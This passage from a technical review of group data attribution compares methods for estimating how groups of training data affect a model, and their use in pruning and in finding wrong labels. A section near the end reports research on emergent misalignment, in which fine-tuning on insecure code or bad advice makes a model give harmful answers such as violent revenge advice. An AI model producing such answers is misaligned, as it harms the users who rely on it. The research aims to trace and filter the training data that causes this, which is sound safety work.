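The first term is the usual sum. The second contains a contribution from every pair of points in the group. This contribution is positive when the two points shift the model in similar directions and can be negative when they shift it in opposite directions. For the four-number example with a test point at 4, the second term changes the estimate from −0.75 to −0.47, which is closer to the true value of −0.375. In the experiments, including this interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six combinations and raised it by as much as 0.67. Random variation between training runs may explain some of the low correlations, but not a gain of that size measured against the same retraining results.

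How well group scores predict the effect of removing data probably depends on the property being measured. If a model generalizes well, the parameters that minimize the training loss also nearly minimize the average test loss. The gradient of the test loss is then close to zero, and so is every influence score. Removing useful data still raises the test loss, whichever direction the parameters move, but only the curvature term captures that. This particularly matters for GGDA because one of its main purposes is to measure a whole test set.

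Both corrections would also remove much of GGDA's speed advantage, because they require computing H⁻¹G(Z) separately for every group. LiSSA takes about 445 seconds per solution on CIFAR-10, so 195 groups would take around 24 hours. Heo and colleagues avoid this by using an approximate Hessian that is easy to invert repeatedly.

### Variation within a group

Choi and colleagues looked at a different weakness of summed scores, which is that they can hide differences among a group's members. They cite GGDA as a method that gives up this detail for efficiency. Their analysis scales up each member's estimated effect on the parameters as if the whole group consisted of copies of that member. The standard group estimate is exactly the average of these scaled effects. An average close to zero can mean that every member has little effect, or that some members have large effects that cancel out.

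They measured the hidden variation as half the variance of the members' individual influence scores. To see whether it predicts errors, they drew 100 random groups for each of three models and compared the estimates with a reference calculation for 100 test examples. With groups of 1 percent of the data, the median correlation between variation and squared error was 0.87 for logistic regression on Dogfish (images of dogs and fish), 0.70 for a small network on MNIST and 0.53 for ResNet9 on CIFAR-10. The correlations weakened for larger groups, falling to between 0.12 and 0.15 when half of the data was removed.

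Choi and colleagues then used the variation to improve the estimate. They split each group into two clusters, calculated each cluster's contribution and weighted each contribution separately to account for the curvature lost with the removed examples. The table shows the median R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. Unlike a rank correlation, R² falls when predictions have the wrong size.

| Model and share of data removed | Plain sum | One weight for the group | One weight per cluster |
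|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfish, logistic regression, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| MNIST, small network, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet9, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 |

On Dogfish, splitting the group accounts for most of the improvement, from 0.891 to 0.945. On ResNet9, most of the improvement comes from rescaling the whole group's estimate, and splitting adds only a small gain, from 0.965 to 0.975. The plain sum already ranked the groups well in all three cases, with Spearman correlations above 0.98.

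A small part of a group can account for much of the group's score, and the score alone does not show this. In one MNIST group of 6,000 images, the two clusters had 5,997 and 3 images and affected several digit classes in opposite directions. Across all 100 groups, leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution reduced the median R² from 0.995 to 0.636.

The high correlations do not contradict the poor results that Basu and colleagues reported for a network on MNIST, because the correlations were measured against a different reference. Choi and colleagues adjusted the trained model to remove the group's loss, while penalizing changes to its predictions and parameters, rather than retraining from scratch. Bae's 2022 work found that influence functions track this response. A score can therefore be accurate by this standard and still fail to predict what a newly trained model would do.

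### Similar members or varied ones?

Clustering similar points reduces the hidden variation that Choi and colleagues linked to errors, but it also produces the kind of redundant groups for which Heo and colleagues found sums unreliable. The groups Heo and colleagues used are quite similar to Grad-K-Means groups, since both depend on the model's predicted probabilities. The main difference is that Grad-K-Means also uses the correct label, so it can put confidently classified points from different classes together.

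The two findings are compatible because low variation does not guarantee an accurate sum. A group of identical points has no variation, but the influence formula can still greatly underestimate the effect of removing it. Choi and colleagues used random groups, which probably differ little from one another in redundancy, so their experiment could not show how much redundancy matters. Similarity helps GGDA because a group's score then describes most of its members, but this does not ensure that the score predicts the effect of removing the group.

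Smaller groups should reduce the problem. If a group's members shift the model in the same direction, the ordinary influence term grows in proportion to group size, while the interaction term grows with its square. Cutting the group size from 400 points to 64 would therefore shrink the interaction term about sixfold relative to the influence term. However, the GGDA removal test removed many groups at once. Twenty percent of MNIST is about 190 groups of 64, and each group's score is calculated as if all the others stay. Individual scores are also calculated as if all other points stay, so comparing them with group scores cannot reveal the error this causes.

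Neither Choi and colleagues nor Heo and colleagues tested GGDA. A direct test would sample Grad-K-Means groups, retrain the model several times without each one, and compare the average change in test loss with the group's score. Fifty groups per model, the number Heo and colleagues used, would be computationally feasible for all four GGDA datasets.

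## Pruning datasets, finding wrong labels and tracing behavior

Group scores could be useful even when they are inaccurate about the size of an effect, since many tasks only require deciding which data to keep or check. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* reports experiments on two such tasks, pruning a dataset and finding wrong labels.

### Pruning

Pruning means discarding the training data that contribute least, to make later training faster. Lakkaraju and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 25, 50 or 75 percent of the training points, retrained the model and measured its test accuracy. Higher accuracy is better here because the discarded data should not have mattered. Each group had 1,024 points, or 256 on HELOC. Each cell in the table gives the result with individual scores, then with group scores. The last column gives the time to compute the scores.

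| Dataset and method | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 89.9 → 92.1 | 84.4 → 90.7 | 74.4 → 87.5 | 493 → 35.2 |
| CIFAR-10, influence (Fisher) | 90.9 → 92.1 | 89.0 → 90.6 | 86.9 → 87.6 | 469 → 33.6 |
| CIFAR-10, influence (LiSSA) | 90.1 → 92.0 | 88.1 → 90.7 | 83.4 → 87.5 | 827 → 443 |
| MNIST, TracIn | 95.8 → 97.5 | 93.6 → 97.1 | 85.8 → 96.1 | 311 → 6.59 |
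| QNLI, TracIn | 74.9 → 85.9 | 64.8 → 84.2 | 46.4 → 83.3 | 1,043 → 100 |
| QNLI, influence (Fisher) | 85.2 → 85.0 | 83.3 → 84.7 | 75.2 → 82.7 | 2,191 → 115 |
| HELOC (logistic regression), TracIn | 70.8 → 72.4 | 56.3 → 72.6 | 47.9 → 71.6 | 6.18 → 0.09 |

Pruning by group scores worked better than pruning by individual scores in nearly every case, and the gap usually widened as more data was removed. On QNLI, the model trained on the quarter of the data left after pruning by individual TracIn scores did no better than guessing between the two possible answers. But the gap depends heavily on the scoring method. With the Fisher influence function on CIFAR-10, it nearly disappears (86.9 and 87.6 percent at the same level of pruning). For CIFAR-10, MNIST and QNLI, the paper's main text reports only the TracIn results, and the smaller gaps are in an appendix.

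Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that grouping "significantly outperforms" individual attribution at this task. But the tables have no figures for removing points at random, so they can't show whether the group scores helped. The CIFAR-10 results give some reason to doubt that they did. The three methods gave almost identical group results at every level of pruning, such as 87.5, 87.6 and 87.5 percent accuracy with three quarters of the data removed. Yet the same methods differed quite a bit in how well they found wrong labels on CIFAR-10, so they probably don't rank groups in the same order. If different rankings lead to the same accuracy, it may hardly matter which groups one removes.

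Lakkaraju and colleagues again took a random part of the last group to meet the target, so if that group was very large, much of the pruning would have been random. This could have happened with Grad-K-Means, which can put confidently classified points from different classes in the same cluster. By the end of training, most of CIFAR-10 may consist of such points. The researchers don't report the cluster sizes or which grouping method they used for these runs.

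### Why individual scores prune badly

Pruning HELOC by individual scores may have gone wrong because it left some models with almost no examples of one class. Four of the runs that removed 75 percent of the data, covering three different models, ended at exactly 47.9 percent accuracy, and one run that removed 50 percent ended at 52.1 percent. The two figures add up to 100, as they would if the models from the first four runs gave every applicant the same answer and the model from the fifth always gave the opposite answer.

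This could happen because, in logistic regression, the gradient for an example is the prediction error times the example's features, and the error has opposite signs for the two classes. If the model slightly overestimates the risk of default on the test set, examples of people who repaid will tend to lower that estimate and get higher scores. Keeping only the top quarter can then discard nearly all the examples of people who defaulted.

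Heo and colleagues observed this kind of collapse directly, in experiments that did include random selection. They scored 5,000 images from MNIST and trained a small network on the highest-scoring ones, using subsets of different sizes, then did the same with FashionMNIST. Networks trained on subsets chosen by ordinary influence scores had a higher test loss than those trained on random subsets. The small subsets contained only a few of the ten classes, so the networks couldn't learn to recognize the others.

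The problem also appeared in a language model. Heo and colleagues selected 13,534 examples for each of seven tasks from about 270,000 examples of instructions and responses, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. Selection by individual influence averaged 57.31 across the tasks, compared with 63.00 for random selection. More than two thirds of that gap comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where influence scored 19.35 and random selection scored 46.75. The methods practically tied on two of the other tasks, and influence did slightly better on one.

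Their remedy is to choose examples one at a time and penalize each candidate for overlapping with those already chosen. Write u(z) for H⁻¹ times the gradient of candidate z, and u(S) for the sum of these over the chosen set S. With g as the loss on the target task and H_g as its curvature, the estimated change from adding z is

−(1/n) ∇g · u(z) + (1/n²) u(S) · H_g u(z) + (1/2n²) u(z) · H_g u(z)

The procedure adds the candidate with the lowest value. The first term is the ordinary influence score, with the sign for adding data instead of removing it. The middle term is the interaction between z and the examples already in S, which makes the procedure less likely to pick a near-duplicate of a chosen example. The last term depends only on z. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar examples overlap if they have the same label but complement each other if their labels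 differ, since together they help determine the boundary between the classes. With this penalty, the average on the seven tasks rose to 66.85, and the MNIST subsets were about as varied as random ones.

These results suggest that pruning by coarse groups works better mainly because it preserves variety. Keeping a group that mixes classes or kinds of example keeps some of each, while pruning by a ranking of single points can discard a whole class. Neither paper tests this inference, and it fits some of the results better than others. On HELOC, for example, Grad-K-Means should mostly separate the two classes, yet the group-pruned models still did well. Comparing group pruning with random pruning, and with random pruning that keeps the classes balanced, would largely show whether variety explains the advantage.

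### Finding wrong labels

To test whether the scores could find wrong labels, Lakkaraju and colleagues randomly changed some training labels, trained a model on the corrupted data and scored the groups. A wrong label should harm the model, so someone checking the labels would start with the lowest-scoring groups. The detection score is the area under the curve of the share of wrong labels found against the share of data checked.

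Checking in random order gives a detection score of about 0.5. The score is also one minus the average position of a wrong label in the queue, so a score of 0.7 means that wrong labels turn up, on average, after 30 percent of the data has been checked. Even a perfect ranking scores slightly below 1, because the wrong labels take up part of the queue. If 10 percent of labels were wrong, the best possible score would be 0.95.

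The table shows the detection scores for different group sizes. The HELOC results are for the smaller neural network.

| Dataset and method | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.707 |
| CIFAR-10, influence (Fisher) | 0.630 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.573 | 0.569 |
| CIFAR-10, influence (LiSSA) | 0.656 | 0.657 | 0.661 | 0.678 | 0.685 |
| MNIST, TracIn | 0.637 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.529 |
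| MNIST, influence (LiSSA) | 0.640 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.534 |
| QNLI, TracIn | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.537 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| QNLI, influence (Fisher) | 0.667 | 0.695 | 0.684 | 0.605 | 0.508 |
| HELOC, influence (LiSSA) | 0.650 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.621 | 0.620 |

The best case for grouping is TracIn on CIFAR-10, where the detection score rose from 0.700 to 0.707 even with groups of 256. That gain moves the average wrong label up only about 350 places in a ranking of 50,000. On QNLI, groups of 4 raised the Fisher influence function's score from 0.667 to 0.695 and cut the time from 2,207 seconds to 493, but with groups of 256 the score fell to 0.508, which is practically chance. TRAK stayed near chance throughout, scoring between 0.48 and 0.55 on these datasets and models. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that ten trained models may be too few for it. The heavy compression of its gradients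 may be another reason.

*Generalized Group Data Attribution* states in its introduction that grouping "outperforms standard DA methods" at both pruning and finding wrong labels. That claim is too strong for wrong labels. Excluding TRAK, groups of 256 did worse than individual scores in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and method reported in the main text. The abstract's more modest claim that grouping "maintains effectiveness" is fair for TracIn and LiSSA with groups of up to 64, but for the Fisher influence function it holds only on some datasets and at smaller group sizes.

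The sudden drop on MNIST between groups of 64 and 256 is a practical problem, because someone with real data wouldn't know in advance at what group size such a drop occurs. They could find out by changing some labels on purpose and checking how well the method detects them at each group size. A much simpler way to find wrong labels is to check the examples with the highest training loss first. Lakkaraju and colleagues did not compare their scores with this method, so it is hard to know whether a detection score of 0.7 is good.

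### Groups that people recognize

Pruning and label checking can use any clusters that work, but someone investigating a model's behavior usually has a particular kind of data in mind, such as the work of one artist. They may also care about properties other than accuracy, such as fairness or robustness. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* proposes property functions for both but reports no experiments on either. Other researchers have since studied recognizable groups and broader kinds of behavior, using methods that do not build on GGDA.

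In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which group of training images contributed most to a picture generated by a diffusion model, a type of model that produces images by gradually removing noise. They score a group by taking the picture's log-probability under the full model and subtracting its log-probability under a model trained without that group. They use a computable lower bound in place of the exact log-probabilities. A positive score means the group made the picture more likely.

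GUDA gets the second model without retraining by briefly fine-tuning the full model to forget one group. The fine-tuning keeps the model close to the original on images outside the group, and for images inside the group it redirects the model toward similar images from outside. If the model follows text prompts, it learns to respond to prompts for the forgotten style with what the original model would have predicted for the same subject in another style. After the fine-tuning, the same set of models can score any number of images.

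On CIFAR-10, with the ten image classes as groups, GUDA picked the same top class as retraining for 72.7 percent of 2,048 generated pictures. GUDA took about two hours and retraining took 208, a speedup of roughly 100 times. Murata and colleagues also fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 60 artistic styles and scored 16 of them. GUDA picked the same top style as retraining for 45.6 percent of 320 pictures, compared with 33.8 percent for a simple measure of visual similarity and about 6 percent expected from guessing. GUDA was only about five times faster than retraining here, because the retrained models also started from the pretrained generator.

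Murata and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results give mixed support to their argument that adding up individual scores is a poor way to judge groups. Averaging individual scores from the DAS method matched the top class 71.6 percent of the time, barely behind GUDA. Its main disadvantage was that it took 35 hours. Summed TRAK scores matched only 11.8 percent of the time, close to the 10 percent expected by chance. The quality of the individual scores may therefore matter more than whether they are added up. All the methods were much weaker below the top position. GUDA's rank correlation with retraining over all ten classes was 0.265, although some of that disagreement may come from random variation in the retrained models.

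### Tracing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Data attribution is difficult here because the harmful training examples may look nothing like the behavior they cause.

In February 2026, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues published *Concept Influence*, a paper from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI with co-authors at EleutherAI and the University of Toronto. It changes what the influence function measures. An ordinary influence function measures a training example's effect on the loss for a particular response, so it tends to favor examples that share words with that response. Concept Influence measures the effect on the model's internal activations along a direction that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil". If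 a(x) is the list of activations for input x and v is the direction, the target is the inner product v · a(x). In GGDA's terms, this inner product is another property function, and the inverse Hessian and training gradients are used as before.

They tested it on four fine-tuning datasets containing extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty math solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on a dataset, they scored every example, removed either the most or the least influential ones, and retrained. Another language model then rated how evil the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

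Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report that the full dataset produced an evil score of about 1 percent, while a small subset of the most influential examples produced about 10 percent. Finding those examples could therefore matter even when a dataset's average effect looks negligible.

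They also tested shortcuts that leave out the Hessian and the parameter gradients. The simplest measures how strongly each training example activates the direction v. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian. It worked well when the training data resembled the behavior, as with extreme opinions, but sometimes failed completely on the faulty math. It was the best method on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. When Qwen2-7B was fine-tuned on only the 5 percent of the data rated safest by this measure, it followed instructions as well as it did after training on everything, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

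In one experiment, Kowal and colleagues grouped training examples that activate the same feature of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features that often correspond to recognizable topics. Unlike GGDA's groups, these can overlap. In one test, the fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to groups about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence traced it to groups about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

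Removing whole groups ranked by Concept Influence also reduced the evil trait more than removing groups ranked by ordinary influence. But this test covered only one model and one dataset, and the groups were broad. The top 20 percent of features by Concept Influence covered 70 percent of the training examples, so a user would have to discard a lot of harmless data along with the harmful data. Kowal and colleagues think that filtering by groups may be more robust than filtering by single examples, but they leave a proper method for future work.

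### Data attribution and its relatives

Concept Influence connects training data to a direction inside the model. Lakkaraju had argued for combining different kinds of attribution in this way a year earlier, in a January 2025 position paper with three Harvard colleagues. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares data attribution with feature attribution and component attribution. Feature attribution measures how much each part of an input, such as a word or a pixel, contributed to an output. Component attribution does the same for parts of the model, such as single neurons or layers.

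Zhang and colleagues argue that feature, data and component attribution rely on the same basic techniques. Researchers can remove or alter something and observe the result, whether by covering part of an image, leaving out a training example or changing a neuron's activation. They can also use gradients to estimate the result without making the change, or fit a linear model that predicts the output from which pieces are present. The three fields also share difficulties, including heavy computation, results that vary between runs and disagreement over how to evaluate attribution scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest borrowing methods across fields. For example, researchers often use the Hessian in data attribution but have hardly tried it in component attribution.

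They acknowledge the opposing view that the fields have different purposes and have done well separately. People selecting training data, for instance, choose between data attribution and other selection methods, and comparing data attribution with methods for finding important neurons does not help them choose. The fields do share techniques, but these are very general, and how useful the unified view is in practice depends on whether borrowing between fields leads to better methods. Concept Influence is an encouraging example of such borrowing.

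Zhang and colleagues suggest that the combination could be useful in three areas. In model editing, which changes a model's parameters to correct a specific mistake, component attribution could locate the part to change and data attribution could select examples for changing it. In steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs, relevant training data could help construct a better vector. In regulation, data attribution could trace biased behavior or copyright infringement to particular training data.

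Regulatory use requires the most accuracy, since a wrong attribution could affect who is liable or who gets paid. GUDA matched the result of retraining for fewer than half of the artistic-style pictures, which would be weak evidence in a copyright dispute. For editing and steering, an attribution only has to give developers a change worth trying, because they can test the changed model directly.
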